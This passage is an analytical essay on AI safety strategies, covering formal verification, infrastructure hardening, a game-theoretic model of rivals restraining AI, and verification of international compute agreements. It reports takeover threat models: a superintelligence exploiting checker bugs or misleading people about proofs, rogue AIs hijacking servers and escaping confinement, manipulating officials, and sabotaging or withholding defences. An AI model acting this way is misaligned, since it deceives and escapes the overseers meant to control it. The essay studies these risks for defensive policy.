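Machine checking partly answers Yudkowsky's argument, because it lets people accept proofs that they couldn't follow themselves. But a checker can only verify mathematical statements. A few well-chosen statements cover nearly everything people care about in a decompressor, but for a molecular machine released into the air, the statements would have to cover weather, human bodies and much else. Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world fully apply there. Machine checking therefore doesn't answer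 Yudkowsky's argument for outputs like this, which are also the most likely to be decisive.

He has also warned that a flawed judge becomes less reliable as the AI searches harder, because a powerful search will find whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Thane Ruthenis applied this to proofs in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Ruthenis argued that if people asked a superintelligence for mathematically verifiable tools, it would design them to exploit bugs in the checker or to make people misunderstand what the tools do. The danger from bugs seems manageable if people use several small, independent checkers. Misunderstanding is the worse danger, because no checker can detect that people have misread a theorem.

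### What a theorem prover could buy

In a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky also discussed the AI that only proves theorems. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes his example of how such an AI could be enough. In it, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. People might get the proof from a "shallow" mathematician, an AI that had learned a vast number of proof patterns without reasoning deeply.

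Such an AI might be fairly safe, but without the aliens, nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop other developers. The obvious candidate is a theorem stating that some AI design is safe. When somebody suggested something similar in a later discussion, the reply was that stating such a theorem for the strawberry task would be more than the whole job of alignment.

Under the hardening plan, AI proves thousands of theorems about programs that people already need, so nobody has to find a single theorem that saves the world. This makes the proofs useful, but it doesn't explain how useful programs would stop a lethal AGI. The plan also loses some of the safety Yudkowsky had in mind, because Claude, which did the zlib port, is a general-purpose model rather than a shallow mathematician. Yudkowsky cautioned that people use much of the same mental machinery for proving theorems as for making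 stone axes and dealing with one another, so an AI that becomes very good at mathematics may pick up other abilities.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to supply the missing step. It proposes using the AI to earn more than $100 billion, for instance in finance or materials science, and spending the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AGI research. This would be affordable by the author's figures, which put the yearly budgets of the American NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion. The agency would then persuade developers to stop and help governments enforce a ban.

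The author calls an earlier version of the plan "stupid" to invite improvements, and admits to having thought least about how to stop the research. One commenter said the plan was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. That seems right, and only the first needs a theorem prover. The agency would also use the AI to break widely used encryption and find unknown software flaws, the same weaknesses that hardening is meant to remove.

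### A barrier that intelligence cannot break

Tegmark and Omohundro make much stronger claims for proofs than ARIA does. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible", and that infrastructure with proofs of safety is probably the only way to avoid extinction.

They begin with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may well find it.

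This is sound in principle for a computer that the axioms describe completely. In practice, a computer with one gibibyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, so the shortest proof that it is safe may be too long to write down, and an attacker may never find a flaw even if there is one. Defenders who fail to find a proof therefore haven't learned that an attacker will succeed. Axioms about the physical world also leave many facts open, so a missing proof may only mean that the system would fail in some imaginable world that differs from ours.

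The plan requires only that nobody can carry out an attack ruled out by a valid proof, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Unlike most defences, such a proof does not weaken as attackers get cleverer. But its assumptions might be false. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof about an AGI in the real world might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". A superintelligence might discover the new physics itself and keep it secret.

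Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of proof for every deployed AGI. They don't expect these AGIs to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify, so AI would have to turn what a network had learned into ordinary code. The network might write the code itself, but they concede that this could require AGI, by which time it may be too late. Otherwise, another AI would have to examine the network's insides to extract the knowledge.

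Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. For simple networks, deciding whether the system has a given alignment property is NP-hard, so the work is likely to become infeasible as networks get larger. For systems that can run any program, no method can decide every case. However, developers don't need a method that works for every system. Programmers often prove that their own program will stop, even though no method can decide this for all programs. Agarwal's result counts against plans to certify a network after training it. It matters less for a plan that discards the network and keeps only code written with a proof in mind, although nobody has shown that such code could do what an AGI does.

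### Which routes of attack proofs can close

ARIA's claims are narrower. In its cybersecurity call, Ammann limits them to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send bits through wires to make code misbehave. She argues that defenders have the advantage here in principle, because they can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, leaving attackers no flaws to find.

Proofs can therefore close the route through **software flaws**, at least in components verified against a good specification. Tegmark and Omohundro point to serious flaws in SSH as an example. They think it's easy to state formally that nobody may get in without valid credentials.

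ARIA's figure of 30–40% for the pure-cyber share of costs draws on 2025 reports by Google Cloud and Verizon. Ammann extends an earlier trend to project a total cost of roughly £10 trillion for 2025, which would make the pure-cyber share £3–4 trillion a year, though she claims only that solving the problem would be worth at least £1 trillion. The percentage is rough because the two reports mainly count break-ins, and a share of break-ins equals a share of costs only if technical attacks cost about as much as the others. Ammann also excludes misconfiguration and physical side channels from pure cyber, but she doesn't list them among the exclusions when she gives the percentage, so the share that proofs could remove may be smaller. Some attackers who can no longer break the software will also switch to stealing passwords.

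**Misconfiguration** can make even a perfect program insecure. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock verified to meet its specification would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros. Proofs can help only if someone thinks to write a rule for the settings. For example, a grid company might require that no setting let a visitor's laptop reach the substations, and a checker could reject any change that broke the rule.

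**Stolen credentials and deception** remain threats for the same reason, since a lock proven secure still opens for anyone who has the key. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, and warn that small groups with the power to cause a catastrophe will become targets. They would have secure hardware enforce fixed conditions, so that deceiving an officer would not be enough to launch a missile. This makes the attacker's job harder, but people must be able to change the conditions when circumstances change, and an AI could then manipulate whoever votes on the changes.

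Proofs help secure software **supply chains** more than ARIA's exclusion suggests. If a program arrives with a proof about the exact instructions that will run, the buyer can check the proof on delivery. A harmful change that violates the specification will fail the check, whoever made it. As Dickson pointed out, hardware has no equivalent, because a buyer can't easily tell whether a chip matches its design.

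**Side channels** leak secrets through effects such as timing, power use and radiation. Suppose a lock compares a 128-digit binary key with the right one and stops at the first wrong digit. It opens only for the right key, so it meets its specification, but it takes slightly longer to reject a key whose first digits are correct. An attacker who can measure this delay precisely can work out the key one digit at a time, in at most 256 attempts instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. A programmer can fix the flaw and prove that the number of steps never depends on the key, but the proof needs an accurate account of how long the processor takes over each step. For physical attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys. They note that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable the device.

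**Engineered pathogens** are harder still. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins, then pays or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins. The approved-list synthesiser that Omohundro described would block this at any company that used one. But the AI would need only one company with an unrestricted machine, and the proof offers no protection against pathogens that already exist.

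Other defences work whatever the source of the disease. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a city in 2042 with filtered indoor air, early warnings from waste water, pocket devices that detect a new virus from one breath, and public instructions for making a vaccine. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out. The arithmetic is plausible, because every infection has to get past all the defences, so partial ones work well together. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, clean air halves that to 1.5, and precautions prevent 60% of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.6 and the disease disappears.

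Finally, an AI or its owners could gain power lawfully. A company might make better products than its rivals, buy those rivals, and become the adviser the government depends on, without any program violating its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that no amount of technical safety work is enough if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its national government. They list "provably compliant governance" as a challenge for future research, but they don't explain how to write the specification.

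### Armour or police

Because so many routes stay open, some researchers think that defence has to mean prevention. In 2022 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody can protect the world from an out-of-control AGI whose goal is to kill everyone, even with the help of an equally capable aligned AGI, without drastic action far outside normal politics, such as preventing anyone from building the dangerous AGI. One of his reasons was the threat of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them.

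Prevention could become very intrusive. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to build a lethal AGI today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors who once watched a few data centres would have to watch ordinary businesses.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that an aligned AGI with a head start could expand into space and build an industry that no later AGI could match. The aligned AGI could then protect people without invading any country. But this requires an aligned superintelligence, which the hardening plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

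To avoid intrusive control, Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give a central authority more power. When attacking is easy, he says, people fight until the strongest takes over, or somebody offers protection and never gives up power. He discusses a proposal for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to examine, and objects that the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. In the May 2026 interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss the same ideal as "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom.

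Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, would not rely on it alone if AGI were close. The criticism he found most compelling was that there may be no time to build it, if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He answered with two policies. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A grid company would then have to pay if a rogue AI used its computers, which would give it a strong reason to install the verified gateway. If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would work only if three international bodies signed a permit every week, and each permit would have to cover all the chips.

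In July 2025 Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. The AI wins the trust of the company and the government, and later kills humanity with a bioweapon. Buterin thought a clean annihilation was unlikely, according to passages quoted in a response by Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. In the scenario, AI transforms the physical world by 2030. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by then, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He wanted defences that "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves.

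Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better when it's available, but said societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody can give everyone body armour. He also agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. His main objection was that the second-strongest AI might also be misaligned or might arrive too late, and even a six-month lead worried him. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought six months would matter little if a takeover required years of building physical infrastructure.

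Abram Demski raised a more basic problem. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would depend on those AIs for their defences. The AIs could supply poor defences or none. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and comparing them with the AI's list, because a missing idea would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant, since companies already neglect worthwhile precautions without anyone concluding that they are evil.

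Verified software helps with only half of Demski's problem. If the specification is good, a checker will reject a defence that the AI has sabotaged. The checker can't reveal a defence that the AI could have built but withheld.

### Three different threats

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different attackers in mind. The least capable are criminals, terrorists and hostile governments using today's AI. They have limited money and patience, so even incomplete defences are worth having if they make attacks slower and more expensive. Yudkowsky's arguments hardly apply to these attackers, because stopping them doesn't require a single decisive act. ARIA's programme addresses this threat most directly, and it is also where the evidence for hardening is strongest. HACMS, for example, kept skilled human attackers out of a helicopter's controls.

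A rogue AI of roughly human ability would be more dangerous than one criminal because it could copy itself. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that such AIs could win by outnumbering people, even if they were no cleverer. Their numbers would depend on how many computers they could use. If a rogue AI hijacked 10,000 servers and ran ten copies on each, it would have 100,000 copies working around the clock. Verified software could prevent it from hijacking many of those servers, and verified confinement could make it harder for the AI to escape in the first place. An escaped AI could still rent computers with money it had earned or stolen.

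People might also get a warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might rebel before it was strong enough to win. It might expect its developers to replace it within months, misjudge its chances, or want something less than control of the world. Defenders who survived an early attempt could study it and close the route it used. Hardening could make a real difference in this case, since the AI has no decisive advantage in intelligence and every blocked route delays it.

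A valid proof holds even against a superintelligence. But the superintelligence can look for a false assumption behind the proof, deceive the people who set the rules, or gain power lawfully, and human defenders can't expect to anticipate everything it might try. Hardened water treatment works and filtered air might slow it down, but nobody has made a good case that they would be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies more on prevention than on hardening. They want powerful hardware to be built so that it won't run any AI that lacks a proof of safety. That would work only if nearly every maker of such hardware took part, since a developer could run an unproven superintelligence in a single large data centre without the restriction.

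## Agreements between rivals to use only verified AI

A government that makes its developers use only verified AI puts them at a disadvantage if developers elsewhere keep using unverified AI. Verification could make this restriction worth accepting if verified AI is useful enough that a country loses little by using nothing else. It could also let each side check that the other is complying with the agreement.

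In the first thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists around the world that people could use the most advanced AI entirely inside systems with numerical safety guarantees, and that those systems could eventually protect humanity from rogue AIs. His targets were to have this protection ready in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, to get more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI from the restricted AI. He argued that if people believed this was achievable, rivals could rationally agree to restrict their AI in the same way.

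### A game with two players

ARIA supports the argument with a simple model of two players, which might be countries or companies. Each chooses either mainstream AI or safe design, which means using superhuman AI only with guarantees. A player's best outcome, worth 1, is to win the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever caused it.

Safe design costs its users something, but only for a while. ARIA assumes that for *T* years they get a share α₀ of the value of mainstream AI, and that the acute risk period then ends and they get all of it. Value that arrives later counts for less, by a yearly factor γ of 1/1.0533, because ARIA took its discount rate from the US central bank's interest rate of 5.33%. The share of the total value that safe design keeps is then:

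α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

If *T* is 10 years, γᵀ is 0.595, so about 60% of the discounted value lies beyond the period of restraint. With α₀ at 16.9%, α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. ARIA's other inputs are:

- Safe design has a 0.6% chance of an accident, and mainstream AI has a 50% chance.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the race. A player who chooses safe design alone has a 5% chance.
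- If mainstream AI wins without an accident, the loser keeps 10% of the value. If safe design wins, the loser keeps 99%, because ARIA has in mind a system that serves many parties.

These give four payoffs:

- Both choose safe design: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.663) = 0.66
- Safe design against a mainstream rival: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Mainstream against a safe rival: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.51
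- Both choose mainstream: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28

| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the rival's choice. If the rival chooses safe design, a player gets 0.66 by choosing it too and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, a player gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe design. "All safe" and "all mainstream" are both equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone.

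Both players prefer "all safe", but they may not reach it. Suppose a player thinks the rival will choose safe design with probability *p*. Choosing safe design gains the player 0.15 if the rival also chooses it and loses 0.20 if the rival doesn't, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above about 57%. Rivals who distrust each other may well put *p* lower than that.

More evidence of danger does little to stop a race that has already started. With these inputs, racing remains the best reply to a racing rival until the chance of a mainstream accident reaches about 93%, because a player who holds back alone will probably lose the race and still suffer the rival's accident.

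Dalrymple thought most people's beliefs ruled out an agreement. He estimated that they expected restraint to last about 30 years and to yield about 3% of the value during that time. On those figures α is 0.23, and each player gets less from mutual restraint (0.23) than from a mutual race (0.28). He hoped a successful programme would change people's expectations to about 13 years and 6%. Mutual restraint would then be barely stable, because a player would get 0.53 by keeping to it and 0.50 by abandoning it.

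### How much depends on the accident risk

The 50% accident risk does most of the work in this model. Write *m* for the chance of an accident with mainstream AI. Restraint by all is stable if a player who keeps to it gets at least as much as one who abandons it:

0.989α ≥ 0.95(1 − *m*) + 0.049α

This simplifies to α ≥ 1.011(1 − *m*). Now set α₀ at 5%, ARIA's minimum. At *m* = 20%, α has to be at least 0.809, so 0.05 + 0.95γᵀ must be at least 0.809 and γᵀ at least 0.799. This holds for about 4.3 years. The same steps give the other rows:

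| Chance of a mainstream accident | Share of value that safe design must keep | Longest stable restraint if α₀ is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 56 years |
| 50% | 0.51 | 14 years |
| 20% | 0.81 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.9 years |

If the risk is only about 1%, no period of restraint is stable.

ARIA's 15-year target therefore makes sense only for players who think mainstream AI has about a 50% chance of ending in disaster. ARIA defends 50% as the "minimally confident" figure, the guess that can be least wrong for someone who knows nothing about the answer. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but governments and companies will act on their own estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around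 10%. At 10%, rivals would have under two years instead of 15.

The other target, that verified AI should deliver more than 5% of the value, hardly matters if the accident risk is 50%, because restraint would be stable for about 13 years even if verified AI delivered nothing in that time. At lower risks, the value it delivers matters a great deal. For ten years of restraint to be stable, verified AI would have to deliver 53% of the value if the accident risk is 20%, and 78% if it is 10%.

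How long restraint lasts also depends on how patient the rivals are. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which ARIA uses in one of its tests, restraint at a 10% accident risk lasts ten years instead of two. But investors who want a 20% annual return would abandon it after about four years even at a 50% risk. A government might be as patient as the 1% rate implies, but a company short of money will not be.

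ARIA assumes that the loser keeps 99% of the value when safe design wins, which means the winner shares almost everything. Suppose the loser kept only 10%, as it does with mainstream AI. With 50% accident risk and ten years of restraint, mutual restraint would then be worth 0.36 and abandoning it would be worth 0.48, so rivals would have to settle who gets the benefits before they could agree on safety.

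### What the model leaves out

ARIA assumes that the acute risk period ends after *T* years and that the full value of AI then becomes available. But nobody has shown that verified AI would end this period. If it never ends, *T* has no limit and α falls to α₀, so permanent restraint would yield about 5% of the full value.

The game also has only two players. Suppose a country needs to be 57% confident that everyone else will hold back, and it has five rivals who are each 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a sixth rival, the chance would be 53%, and the country would do better to race.

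The players also agree about the risks, which real rivals do not. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay. Even people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate stopped, because each expected the others to contribute less. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file plans in advance for what they would do if specific warning signs appeared, and forfeit a bond if they fail to act. This would make it easier to predict what rivals will do, though it wouldn't reveal what they are doing in secret.

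Finally, the model doesn't let a player promise safe design and then build mainstream AI. Adding that option shows why verification matters. Suppose the accident risk is 20% and the other inputs stay the same. An honest player gets 0.66 and an undetected cheat gets 0.79, so each player is tempted to cheat. If the other side discovers the cheating in time to rejoin the race on equal terms, the cheat gets only 0.44. A cheat therefore does worse on average than an honest player once the chance of such a discovery is above about 39%. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation, but they would need to catch enough of them early.

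### What a certificate can tell a rival

Dalrymple wanted ARIA's tools to become part of a "global assurance mechanism", through which rivals would exchange certificates from their AI systems. ARIA required open-source code for the modelling and proof tools partly because a patchwork of patents would hinder such a mechanism.

Suppose one country sends another the controller for a power station, with its specification, its world model and a proof. The second country can check the proof to confirm that the controller meets the specification within the model. But it still wouldn't know whether the power station runs that controller, which is the problem Dickson raised about DNA synthesisers, or what the first country is running elsewhere.

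Under an agreement to use *only* verified AI, each country has to account for its chips to show that it hasn't trained an unverified system. Certificates alone can't show this, because a country could supply a thousand valid ones and still train an unverified system in another building.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two main tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues consider computing on thousands of AI chips over several months, so the rules would not cover a student training a small model.

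### Checks on declared computing

A state that lets foreign inspectors examine its AI might give away valuable secrets, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that there may be no inspector that every party would trust with that much access. It proposes building hardware that does the checking instead.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, developed this design in work for ARIA and described it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A small extra processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors what it does. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the processor would sit in a sealed enclosure and control all data entering or leaving the AI chip. It could count the chip's operations and record fingerprints of the training data without revealing the data themselves. If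 somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

Such a device could also help show that a chip was not used for a secret training run, which no proof about a single program can show. If the device accounts for every operation the chip performed, and all of them were part of the declared work, the chip had no capacity left for a secret run.

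Rivals would still need to trust the device. China might reasonably suspect a guarantee processor designed by an American company, and the United States might suspect a Chinese one. Ansari reports that the processor's designers recommend open designs that anyone can examine, and Baker and colleagues discuss comparing scans of finished chips with those designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) begins with the conditions for trust that engineering cannot provide.

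Most of the methods that would tell rivals the most are not ready. Ansari rated 20 of them in April 2026, and Baker and colleagues had assessed six broad approaches the year before. The table combines their findings with the points about certificates above:

| Method | What it can show a distrustful party | Readiness in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged certificates | One system meets a specification | Works for some software | No evidence about other systems |
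| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a known building | Usable now | Needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Possible violations of any kind | Usable now | Unknown success rate |
| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Usable now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Secure areas on existing chips | Which program ran on a chip | On sale, but not secure enough for treaties | Attackers have broken similar designs |
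| Replaying logged training | A declared training run happened as described | Needs research | Misses runs that nobody declared |
| Guarantee processors | How much computing a chip did, and on what | Needs research | Years from wide use |

Replaying logged training lets an inspector check a training run by repeating only part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer faked 5% of the intervals, replaying 60 of them would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. However, a clever developer may construct data or code that passes the replay and still misleads the inspector. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved problems.

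According to Ansari, software that infers from electricity use and network traffic whether chips are training an AI has reached 95% accuracy when the chips' owners weren't trying to fool it. At that accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training runs and the software has the same error rate on forbidden and permitted jobs, it will catch nine or ten and raise about 50 false alarms. Researchers are now working on deliberate evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia chips, including some in which training was hidden inside the ordinary running of a finished model.

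Another approach is to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this with a gateway device that both sides could trust. It might be possible to fit something like this to existing chips, which would save years, but so far the gateway is only an outline design.

Time is the biggest problem for the chip-based methods. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip monitoring and another four years to deploy it widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. On ARIA's assumptions, restraint at a 20% accident risk is stable for 4.3 years, so it would collapse before the chips for checking it were in place. Any agreement in the next few years would have to start with inspectors, informants and existing sensors.

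### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI has proposed an agreement that could take effect before verified AI exists. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. People could still use existing models and develop narrow ones, such as those that drive cars.

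The agreement asks nothing of formal verification. Nobody would have to write a specification of safety or model the physical world, because inspectors would be counting operations. In exchange, it asks a great deal of the inspectors:

- Intelligence agencies and police would find the AI chips that already exist, and the coalition would track every new one from the factory.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.
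- Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.
- The coalition would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The limit is so low because it makes reaching 10²⁴ operations slow enough that inspectors have a good chance of noticing. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages half of that in practice, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

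But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, the same 16 chips could reach the same ability in about five months. They therefore propose restricting research, although they say they dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this. Checking on research still looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper, without the electricity and cooling that could reveal a data centre.

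MIRI says the halt might last for decades. In ARIA's model, a halt that long would be unstable under most of the beliefs considered, but not under MIRI's. A player who puts the risk of an accident at 90% would accept restraint for up to 56 years, even if the permitted AI delivered only 5% of the value. The two organisations' different views of the risk partly explain why they favour different remedies.

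Scher and colleagues also considered relying on defensive technology and rejected it. They think AI will probably produce at least one weapon that is too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, they expect AI to become good at attacking before people have finished hardening everything. The earlier evidence of slow patching and slow adoption supports this second point.

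They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. Because the chips would continue to exist, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed it could take stronger action to disrupt the work. Yudkowsky asked Critch what would happen to countries that refused to join Critch's pivotal process. Under this agreement, the coalition would force such countries to stop.

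### The chips that nobody declares

The agreement works only if inspectors can find hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on controlling known facilities and much less on finding unknown ones.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Once tracking works, inspectors need to find only the chips that owners hid before the agreement began.

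Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had identified facilities holding just 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large facilities.

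Satellite images can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment if the facility is big enough. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every facility that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that used less. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outward features. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

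With those detection limits, MIRI's thresholds would be hard to enforce by satellite. On the same assumption about speed as before, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. A thousand would take about three weeks, and the hundred in the container less than eight months. So the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect could break the agreement many times before anyone looked at the image. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But they would need to detect sites with about a hundredth as many chips, and even then informants would probably have to supply much of the evidence.

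Higher thresholds would be easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than six years. But a higher threshold permits much more capable AI, so it would be of little use to anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which may be the hardest part.

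Export controls offer a way to practise verification. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China and needs to know where the chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that methods for tracking them could later serve an international agreement. One of the most promising is to have trusted computers send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a prompt reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the network would catch a smuggled chip only if the chip replied, and the owner of a hidden cluster would disconnect its chips.

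### The prospects for consensus in 2026

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its programme in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he still believed in the original vision but no longer saw much point in paying a team to develop abilities that he expected AI companies to produce anyway.

Ammann's second reason for changing course, which she gave in May 2026, was that she thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She didn't explain how she reached this view, but it fits the model. Faster progress means rivals have to agree sooner, with less evidence about how useful verified AI is and no hardware ready to check compliance.

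Governments can also agree on less demanding measures than the gatekeepers Ammann wrote about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that countries are converging on tests for extreme dangers before a model's release. It cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which requires such tests, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. Testing is much weaker than proof, for the reasons that led Dalrymple to look for guarantees, but rivals already know how to do it.

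According to Mengesha, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also voluntarily committed, in their safety policies, to withhold a model if the required safeguards aren't in place. But Anthropic has noted that the required safeguards can be lowered if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. The same reasoning applies in ARIA's game, where the best reply to a racing rival is to race. Voluntary commitments could still be useful, since Baker and colleagues suggest them as one way to try out verification methods before a treaty depends on them.

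Others want a halt, and Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Their proposal is closer to what MIRI wants than to ARIA's original plan, because it would stop the work instead of requiring proofs. As a fallback, MIRI has urged governments that aren't ready for a halt to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must.

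Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought that even if both countries paused, somebody else would probably reach the same point in only a couple of years unless the pause was enforced elsewhere.

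## How far ahead and how much time each plan needs

Rivals can catch up while a developer does safety work. The six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated would help some plans a lot and others very little. A decisive act requires one project to be ahead of every other developer, while hardening requires defenders to finish before attackers arrive, whoever has the best AI. ARIA's original plan falls between these because it needed all the leading developers to put their most powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

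| | Decisive act | Gatekeeper adopted by all leading developers | Hardening with whatever AI is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be ahead of whom | One careful project, ahead of every other developer | No single developer, but all must adopt it before any of them builds something dangerous without it | Defenders, ahead of attackers |
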